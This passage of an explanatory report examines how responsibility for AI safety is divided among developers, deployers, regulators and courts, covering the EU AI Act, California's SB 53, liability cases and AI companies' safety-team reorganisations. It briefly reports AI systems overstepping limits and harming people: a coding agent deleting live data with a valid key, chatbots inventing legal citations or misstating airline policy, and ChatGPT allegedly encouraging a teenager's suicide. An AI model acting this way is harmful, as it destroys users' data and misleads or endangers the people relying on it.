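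The main evidence is a comparison with nine industries or groups of industries: cybersecurity, aviation, cars, medicines, medical devices, nuclear and chemical plants, finance, food, and a group covering shipping, railways and fire safety. According to the essay, the organisation that operates a dangerous product has its own safety duties in all of them. Banking is one of the closest parallels. In 2011 American regulators issued guidance telling banks to manage the risks of the mathematical models they used, including those built by other companies. Banks were supposed to have these models challenged by people who understood their limits and had not built them.

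The comparison is good evidence that operators of dangerous technology often need safety staff, but weaker evidence that every organisation using AI does. The essay credits the language model Claude with helping to find the eight comparisons beyond cybersecurity, and a search for supporting cases will tend to find them. Companies that use laptops don't employ specialists in battery fires, because the manufacturers handle that risk well enough. Manufacturers in the nine industries also have heavy duties, so the comparison doesn't show that a specialist would do more good at a bank than at an AI developer.

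The essay cites a 2025 survey by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the company Credo AI, in which about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. The survey covered more than 670 professionals, many of them probably in organisations that already took governance seriously. About half of the people doing such work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments, which the essay takes as a sign that paperwork is spreading faster than technical skill. The essay also reports that 70% of banking firms used AI agents in some way, while fewer than 12% described their governance as well defined and resourced. Both figures rely on firms' descriptions of themselves, and "in some way" could include a small trial.

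In a survey by Sinch, which sells customer-messaging services, 74% of organisations with AI agents talking to customers had shut one down or withdrawn it. The figure was 81% among those with the most developed governance. The essay's explanation is that better-governed organisations notice more failures. That may be true, but such organisations might also run more agents or try riskier ones.

The essay cites low acceptance rates at AI safety training programmes, from about 1.5% at the Anthropic Fellows programme to 15% at SPAR, as evidence that enough trained people exist. These rates don't show how many rejected applicants were capable, and the same people may have applied to several programmes. Stephen McAleese's count of 1,100 full-time AI safety workers is also small compared with the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States. The essay reasonably answers that existing risk departments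 could learn much of the work and that the largest users of AI should come first.

The essay also makes two concessions to the specialist view. Some research, including most work on the internal computations of the leading models, needs access that only developers can give. The essay also accepts that developers' own controls have to be decisive against help with biological weapons or other mass-casualty attacks, because no hospital or bank could repair the damage afterwards. It calls such cases a small share of the problem. That is surely right by number of incidents, but someone who gives catastrophic risk more weight could accept every premise of the essay and still want most specialists to work at the developers.

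The essay also overstates Barak's support, citing Barak as a strong backer of formal safety duties for organisations that deploy AI. Barak called for protection at every stage, including monitoring after release, but did not ask deployers to hire safety staff. A later version of the essay, *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, replaced "has to" in the title with "should".

### How the cloud divides security

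Cloud computing is the most detailed precedent for the factory-gate argument. When a hospital keeps patient records with a cloud provider, the provider secures its own infrastructure "of" the cloud, such as buildings, hardware and networks, while the hospital secures what it puts "in" the cloud. The hospital decides which employees can open the records and has to cancel their access when they leave. According to *Why AI safety has to live wherever AI is deployed*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, holds that an organisation can delegate the work of managing a risk but not the accountability for it.

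Dividing responsibility between a platform and its customers works when each side can do its part. The PocketOS deletion shows what happens when one side can't. Nobody broke into Railway's machines, and the command came with a valid key, so Railway could say it had met its responsibilities. Limiting the key was PocketOS's job, but Techzine reports that Railway's keys didn't allow fine-grained permissions, so PocketOS had no good way to do it. Railway also reportedly carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. PocketOS could still have kept a recent backup somewhere else.

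Dividing responsibility between two parties also leaves no obvious place for the company that made the agent or the one that trained the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* tries to include them. It asks the agent's developer to limit permissions to the current task, and it makes whoever controls the product that people use responsible for isolating the agent from other systems. If neither the agent's developer nor the model's developer controls the product, that job goes to "the deployer and cloud platform", two organisations that could each reasonably expect the other to do it.

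Barak wanted developers to look for suspicious patterns of use, but *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* notes that developers don't see all the use of their models through services such as Amazon's Bedrock, which run models for other companies' customers. If someone used a model there to plan an attack, the people best able to recognise it might not see it. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to make the host responsible for monitoring would cover this case if the host had staff who knew what to look for.

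### "I didn't make the gun"

Even a clear division of duties depends on what engineers think their job includes. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who built AI systems at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Most of them assembled software from modules, self-contained parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work. Modules let large teams work quickly, but they also gave the engineers a reason not to think about harm beyond their own module.

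People who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared his position to making the equipment that makes pipe, which someone else then turns into a gun barrel. He said he didn't know how he could prevent the harm "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a machine translation demo from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had used, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who deployed the service had final responsibility.

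A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies worked closer to the finished product. He worried about security flaws and chose customers with some care, but he was glad that programme managers dealt with users, because it let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". So the duty did not automatically pass to the last person in the chain, although the translator had assumed it would.

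Nobody in these accounts is obviously acting in bad faith. One participant said his employer gave him no time to think about responsible AI, and others passed the ethics forms to contractors. People usually raise the problem of many hands after an accident, but these engineers had divided the responsibility in advance.

Some of them did act beyond their module. One team removed parts of a tool that would have made it easy to turn face-detection software into software that identifies people. A determined customer could still add the missing parts with more work. Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning to nine at night and realised that the system would report them for resting. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up, but the company learned nothing from this and could accept a similar contract.

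Widder and Nafus describe three remedies. Companies could keep the modules and have each engineer add known flaws to a document passed along with the model. They could strengthen the links between firms through contracts and harder questions from customers. Or they could give up general-purpose parts and build each system with the people it will affect. One project of the third kind held weekly meetings with community health workers for 19 months, then fortnightly ones for six more months, to produce a patient intake form. Few hospitals could buy software that way. The second remedy seems most practical for them, because a hospital can refuse to buy a triage assistant until the seller explains how it performs on breathing problems.

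The study can't show how common these attitudes are, because the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts and all but one participant were men. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT's release, when fewer products depended on a handful of large models. Later research has not filled the gap. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of several years of studies, found relatively little research on supply chains and predicts that they will matter more.

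### Who knows and who can act

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds a mismatch between legal responsibility for AI hiring tools and technical control over them. An employer might be legally responsible for a biased tool whose model only a supplier can change.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that the organisation at the end of the supply chain may not know about a risk because suppliers keep it confidential or are unaware of it themselves, or because it appears only when their parts are combined. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, which is similar to the American Medical Association's proposal for clinical AI. Who knows about a risk and who can prevent the harm depend on the kind of failure.

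| Kind of failure | Who has the information | Who has the power to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice:** a triage assistant underrates severe asthma | The developer can find the error by testing. The hospital knows that breathless patients use the assistant. | The developer can retrain the model. The hospital can send these patients straight to a nurse. |
| **Misuse of harmless-looking output:** a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails | Email services can check the link. The model's host can see the account's other requests. | Email services can block the message, and the host can close the account. |
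| **An agent that goes beyond its task:** it deletes live data | The customer knows which data matter. The cloud platform knows which commands nobody can undo. | The customer and the agent's developer can limit its access. The platform can offer narrow permissions and require confirmation. |
| **Help with a mass-casualty weapon** | Mainly the developer, if it tests for this before release. | Mainly the developer, which can add safeguards or withhold the model. Once it publishes a model for anyone to download, it can't take it back. |
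| **A bad combination of parts:** a hiring tool built by several companies rejects good applicants from one group | Perhaps nobody at first. Each supplier knows its own part, and only the employer sees the results. | The employer can test the whole tool and stop using it, but usually needs the suppliers to repair it. |

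## How governments and courts divided the duty, 2023 to 2026

Governments have mostly avoided choosing between the specialist view and the shared-duty view. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each set up a specialist body for AI, and each also relies on existing regulators for medicine, finance and transport. The EU has gone furthest in defining the duties of developers and deployers, but it has postponed many of those duties until December 2027. Courts have had to decide who pays for harm, and they have rarely excused businesses and professionals who blame the software.

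### A specialist body or the existing regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which made it one of the largest government teams testing AI models. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release, so it relies on developers agreeing to give it access. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a much smaller team within the government's standards agency. It also set out to test models by agreement, and Congress gave it up to $10 million to start work in 2024.

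The European Commission's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office's powers over general-purpose models escalate. For example, if the office suspects that a model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, it can demand the developer's test results. If the results are inconclusive, it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and require access to the source code. It can then order the developer to add safeguards or, in an extreme case, to withdraw the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

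The office gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is few people for the job. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the office's responsibilities at well over 100, and Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In July 2026 an EU law gave the office more systems to supervise. The law also calls on the Commission to provide adequate money and staff, but names no sum. The EU can therefore compel developers, which Britain cannot, but it has fewer technical staff than Britain.

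The case for a specialist body is that one team can test a model on behalf of every hospital and bank that uses it. Few people know how to do this work, and spreading them across a dozen regulators might leave each regulator with too few to do it well. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons may also require secret information that a financial regulator has no reason to hold.

Britain instead relied on existing regulators for most everyday uses of AI. Its 2023 white paper asked them to apply five general principles, including safety and accountability, within their own fields. These regulators are often far larger than any AI institute. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British banks and other financial firms, has around 5,000 staff and can fine a firm or withdraw its permission to trade.

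An existing regulator can also act without understanding how a model works. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, accusing the company of withholding video of the dragging, among other things.

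This design works less well for products that cross the boundaries between regulators. A medical regulator usually asks what a manufacturer intends a product to do, so a general-purpose chatbot that answers health questions may fall outside its remit. A regulator with authority over a hospital's triage assistant may lack the staff to check whether an update to the underlying model has changed the assistant's advice.

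The EU combines the designs. The AI Office supervises AI systems made by the provider of their underlying general-purpose model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For example, a complaint about OpenAI's own chatbot could go to the AI Office, while a complaint about a hospital's assistant built on the same model would go to a national authority. An advisory panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities.

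### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide who gets a loan, screen job applicants or sort emergency patients. The provider, which puts the system on the market, must manage its risks, check its data, document how it works, test whether it meets the Act's requirements and keep monitoring it after sale.

The deployer has a shorter list in Article 26, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full. A hospital with a high-risk triage assistant would have to:

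- use it according to the provider's instructions
- make sure that any data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell patients when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them
- suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if following the instructions might endanger people

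The requirement for authority could help the nurse who sees an assistant telling breathless patients to wait. But the Act lets the hospital organise its own staff, so it doesn't guarantee that this nurse could switch the system off. The patient has no duties under the Act, because someone using AI for a personal purpose doesn't count as a deployer.

Article 4 comes closest to the shared-duty view. It covers every provider and deployer, including those whose systems are not high-risk, and concerns AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains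 that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for smaller businesses, and did not suit every organisation.

That concession is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less reassuring for a clinic like the British one where a distracted clerk saved a false diabetes diagnosis. Article 4 applies to the most organisations, yet its duty is one of the easiest to satisfy. An EU clinic could probably comply by running a training session that did nothing to prevent the same mistake.

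### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, an organisation can take on a provider's duties in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

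The last route matters most for general-purpose AI. If a hospital bought a chatbot meant for writing letters and started using it to sort emergency patients, the hospital would replace the original provider as the provider of what is now a high-risk system. This gives the duty to the party that chose the dangerous use, even though it may know very little about the model.

The Act tries to fix this by requiring the original provider to help. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. But a provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms might be enough. Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must still sign a written agreement on what information and help they will give,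 and a hospital whose supplier refuses to sign one would be unwise to go ahead.

It is also unclear how much an organisation can change an AI system before becoming its provider. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that adds its own instructions to an assistant every month could easily be unsure when its changes amount to a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

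### What changed in 2026

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* notes. That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The technical standards that providers needed were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates that now apply.

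| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on harmful practices, and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system; enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material; the deadline for some older systems to mark AI-generated content |
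| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for loans, hiring and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the difficulty will return if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and that the EU mainly bought itself time, leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay leaves loan applicants without the Act's protections against badly designed scoring models for another 16 months.

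The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes divides the duty according to what each party can control. A provider breaks the law if it releases a system that is intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. The ban thus requires providers to guard against one of the harms that even Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers should prevent.

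### A bank that buys its credit scores

Suppose an EU bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software company. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1,000, and the bank normally refuses anyone below 600. Once the rules apply in December 2027, the software company will be the provider and the bank will be the deployer.

1. Before the sale, the software company shows that the model meets the Act's requirements and writes instructions that describe its limits.
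2. Before using the model, the bank assesses how it might affect people's fundamental rights. It lists the groups at risk and explains how applicants can complain, then sends the results to the authority that supervises it.
3. In use, a trained loan officer oversees the model and has the authority to overrule it. The bank tells applicants that an AI system is involved.
4. After some months, the officer notices that people who have recently changed their surname tend to score about 80 points too low, because the model can't find their earlier credit history. Most of them are women who have married or divorced. Someone who should have scored 650 gets 570, and the bank refuses the loan.
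5. The bank suspends the model and reports the fault to the software company and the authority. If the refusals broke EU discrimination law, the Act treats this as a serious incident, and the bank must inform the software company immediately.
6. The software company corrects the model.

The bank has to find the fault because it sees the applicants, and the software company has to repair it because it controls the model. If either neglects its part, the other may be unable to make up for it. The 2026 amendments also let the bank use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for other biases when other data isn't enough, but they don't require it to look for them.

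The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* describes a deal under which national authorities remain responsible for supervising banks and other financial institutions, even where the AI Office supervises similar systems elsewhere. A bank that follows existing financial rules on internal governance also meets the Act's duty to monitor the model, so it doesn't need a second monitoring system. The protection then depends on how good its existing system is.

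The bank would become the provider if it sold the scores under its own brand, although its contract with the software company could divide the obligations differently. It would also become the provider if it retrained the model on its own customers' data in a way that the software company had not assessed and that affected whether the model met the requirements. If it instead used a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants, it would have to document and test the chatbot without having seen how the chatbot was trained.

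Some protections already apply. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had refused to explain a woman's score in detail. SCHUFA argued that only the lender makes a decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under data protection law if the lender relies on it heavily. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

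### California's rules for the largest developers

California's SB 53 places its duties on AI developers themselves. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to those that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that only the most expensive models reach. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

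Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management was still voluntary. California's SB 53 made part of that practice mandatory. It is narrower than the 2024 bill that Andrew Ng opposed and the governor vetoed, and it doesn't make developers pay for the harm their models cause.

SB 53 would place no duties on the hospital or the bank. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. A triage error that killed one patient at each of 60 hospitals would not count. The law adopts the catastrophic definition of AI safety and leaves ordinary failures to other rules.

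SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than the EU's. California can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. The law relies more on publicity, since journalists, investors and employees can compare what a company does with what it promised.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

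These laws mainly set out what people must do before anything goes wrong. Liability law determines who pays afterwards, which influences how careful people are beforehand. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of harm on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can avoid it most cheaply.

Suppose a triage assistant's asthma error will cause £4,000 of expected harm a year at each hospital that uses it. The developer can prevent the error everywhere by retraining the model for £100,000. Alternatively, each hospital can send patients with breathing problems to a nurse, at a cost of £3,000.

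| | 100 hospitals use it | 20 hospitals use it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if nobody acts | £400,000 | £80,000 |
| Cost if the developer retrains the model | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Cost if every hospital uses a nurse | £300,000 | £60,000 |

With 100 hospitals, the developer is the least-cost avoider. If the law made the hospitals liable instead, each would sensibly spend £3,000 to avoid £4,000 of harm, and together they would spend £200,000 more than necessary. They could share the cost of the retraining, but they would first have to agree on how to split it.

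With 20 hospitals, the answer is reversed. A developer liable for the harm would rather pay £80,000 in compensation than £100,000 for retraining, so patients would keep getting the bad advice unless the developer paid the hospitals to use nurses. The same error can therefore call for a different rule depending on how many organisations use the model.

Courts will seldom have figures this clear. Preventing some harms also requires both precautions, as in Varian's weakest-link case, for which he recommended a standard of care for each party. The principle supports holding developers liable for faults that appear wherever people use a model, but less so for harm that arises when one hospital uses a model in an unusual way.

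The EU's new Product Liability Directive fits the first kind of case. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, which could be very difficult with an AI model. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court will presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

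Under the directive, a hospital's carelessness doesn't reduce what a developer owes an injured patient, though the patient's own fault can. The developer also can't exclude its liability by contract. A hospital that substantially modifies a product can become liable as a manufacturer, much as it can become a provider under the AI Act.

The loan applicants could not claim compensation under the directive, because it covers death, injury, and damage to property and data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. They would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to sue people and organisations, including deployers, whose carelessness with AI caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims that a hospital was careless in using an assistant therefore still depend on each country's law.

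### Blaming the chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and described the argument as "a remarkable submission". The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. In February 2024 it ordered Air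 Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but its reasoning would apply easily to the hospital. A hospital that offers patients an assistant can hardly expect to avoid responsibility by saying that "the AI got it wrong". The ruling did not decide whether a deployer could recover the money from its supplier.

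Blaming AI has not excused lawyers either. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but that lawyers already had a duty to make sure their filings were accurate.

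Fines did not stop lawyers from filing invented citations. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines were too weak a deterrent, so she publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from a case. One had added citations invented by ChatGPT, and the other two, whose names were on the documents, had failed to catch them. A month earlier, England's High Court had warned that lawyers who file false citations could face contempt proceedings. It also said that the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to prevent such filings, so they share the duty with the lawyer who files the document.

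Moffatt and the lawyers all trusted a chatbot's answer, but the lawyers had a greater legal duty to check it because checking citations was already part of their job. By the same reasoning, a nurse who passes on an AI assistant's advice has a greater duty to question it than a patient who receives it.

### Blaming the user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and given him information about suicide methods. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company replied that Raine's own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI said its terms forbade users to ask for advice on self-harm and told them not to rely on the answers as their only source of truth. It also said his chats showed that he had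 had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT and had appealed to people around him without getting a response. The family's lawyer answered that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

California juries can reduce compensation in proportion to the user's share of the fault, so OpenAI's argument could lower an award without defeating the claim. But the terms of use are a poor safeguard against deaths. A 16-year-old in a crisis is among the people least able to protect himself by obeying a contract, while OpenAI could change how ChatGPT responds to every teenager in distress. OpenAI also can't easily call this use unforeseeable, because it had written a rule against it.

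El Cronista's *If you used ChatGPT before turning 18* describes a proposed class action from 13 October 2026 over children's data. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's terms are void for anyone who accepted them as a minor, because California law bars minors from making certain contracts on their own. They also allege that ChatGPT kept talking to a girl after she said she was 12, although OpenAI's minimum age is 13. A judge still has to decide whether the case can go ahead as a class action. If the argument about minors succeeds, it could also weaken OpenAI's reliance on its terms in cases like Raine's.

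Terms of service help a developer even less when the victim was not the user. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued in a federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal suit because of the state one, but on 13 April 2026 he let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate does not have to answer for any misuse by her, but OpenAI could still argue that her son's actions, not its product, caused her death.

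OpenAI makes a related argument in a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, brought by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that in September 2026 the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. A developer can't be expected to infer a shooting from ordinary questions, but OpenAI's argument is weaker if the conversations contained clear signs of one.

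Raine's parents filed their case in San Francisco Superior Court, which in February 2026 ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be handled together. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) called several basic questions in those cases unsettled. One is whether ChatGPT is a product, since American product liability law generally doesn't cover services and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". In a similar case against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot's design, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will review that decision. The EU's directive avoids this dispute by defining software as a product.

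State governments have begun to sue as well. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media. A state can sue without waiting for a bereaved family to find a lawyer, and it can ask a court to change how the company treats all its users.

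## Safety teams inside AI companies, 2020 to 2026

AI developers decide which of their staff are responsible for safety long before a regulator or court reviews their work. Since 2020, several of the largest have set up a safety team and later moved it or broken it up. Managers usually say that safety work works better close to the people who build the product. This is the argument for embedded safety work, where people work on safety inside research or product teams and report to those teams' managers. The argument against it is that these managers want to release the product, so the company also needs independent oversight, meaning checks by people who do not report to those whose work they check.

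### Microsoft, Meta and the product teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the members to other teams, leaving about seven, and in March 2023 it cut the rest. According to the newsletter Platformer, a vice president told the team in 2022 that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that the team's work was moving into the product teams rather than disappearing. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company.

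Both of his statements could be true, and together they show a problem with the plan. If the pressure for speed was strong enough to displace a separate team, the product teams that took over its work faced it too.

Meta broke up two teams of this kind. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers and ethicists who looked for possible harms in new products, and said it would put the effort into teams that dealt with specific issues. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into its generative AI product group, saying this would bring them closer to the development of its main technologies. People who make that move may see new features months earlier, but their promotions may also depend on launching them.

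### What responsible-AI staff told interviewers

Two interview studies from this period describe what such jobs were like. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Many said that their organisations acted on responsible AI mainly after bad publicity or outside pressure, and that people volunteered to do much of the work on top of their normal jobs. They hoped the work would become part of every product's ordinary development, with clear accountability and support from senior leaders.

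That is a demand for more structure, even though it sounds like the shared-duty view. A company that dissolves a central team and tells everyone to take responsibility has supplied the shared responsibility these practitioners asked for, but not the structure.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, focusing on technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They identified three barriers. First, product launches took priority over ethics. Second, companies rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to measure. Third, ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on knowing whom to ask and on colleagues who trusted them, and each reorganisation broke some of those connections. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised groups.

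Both samples are small, and people who feel frustrated may be more willing to talk to researchers. The interviews also took place before the largest AI developers had grown to their present size. But the finding about reorganisations doesn't depend on which way the staff move. Even a sensible move sets a safety team back, and a company that moves its team every year may never make up the loss.

### OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams

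OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, led the team, which aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was a clear example of treating safety as a distinct discipline, with its own staff, research problem and budget.

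OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied the 20% of computing power it had promised. A dedicated team is therefore not necessarily independent. Superalignment had to request computing power from the same managers who were allocating it to products, much as NASA's safety offices relied on the shuttle programme for funding.

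In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to help employees and the public understand the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. A month later it closed another team, AGI Readiness, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for more powerful systems. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment too. The team's six or seven members moved to other work, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change routine. Mission Alignment did not test models or approve releases, so outsiders can infer very little from its closure about whether the next model would be dangerous. The loss of Superalignment, which journalists often list beside it, was a bigger event because that team did technical research.

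### Safety moves under research

OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which summarises a report in *Wired*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head, reporting to Glaese.

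Chen's reason for the integration was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner after training, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. He said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

A hypothetical example shows why this is a serious argument. If it takes ten days to test thoroughly whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a finished model waits 60 days for release, testers who start after training have 50 days left to fix whatever they find. If the wait falls to 12 days, they have only two days. Testers who work alongside the researchers can start on half-trained versions of the model, and may find the problem while it is still easy to correct.

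These numbers are also why critics worry about independence. When only two days remain before launch, someone has to decide whether a troubling result justifies a delay. Under the new structure, the safety staff take that question to an executive who is also responsible for research. Glaese's background is in alignment, so she may well side with them, but a successor working under the same structure might not.

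*OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. By Ali and her colleagues' account, the repetition itself would do some harm.

### Was the Preparedness team disbanded?

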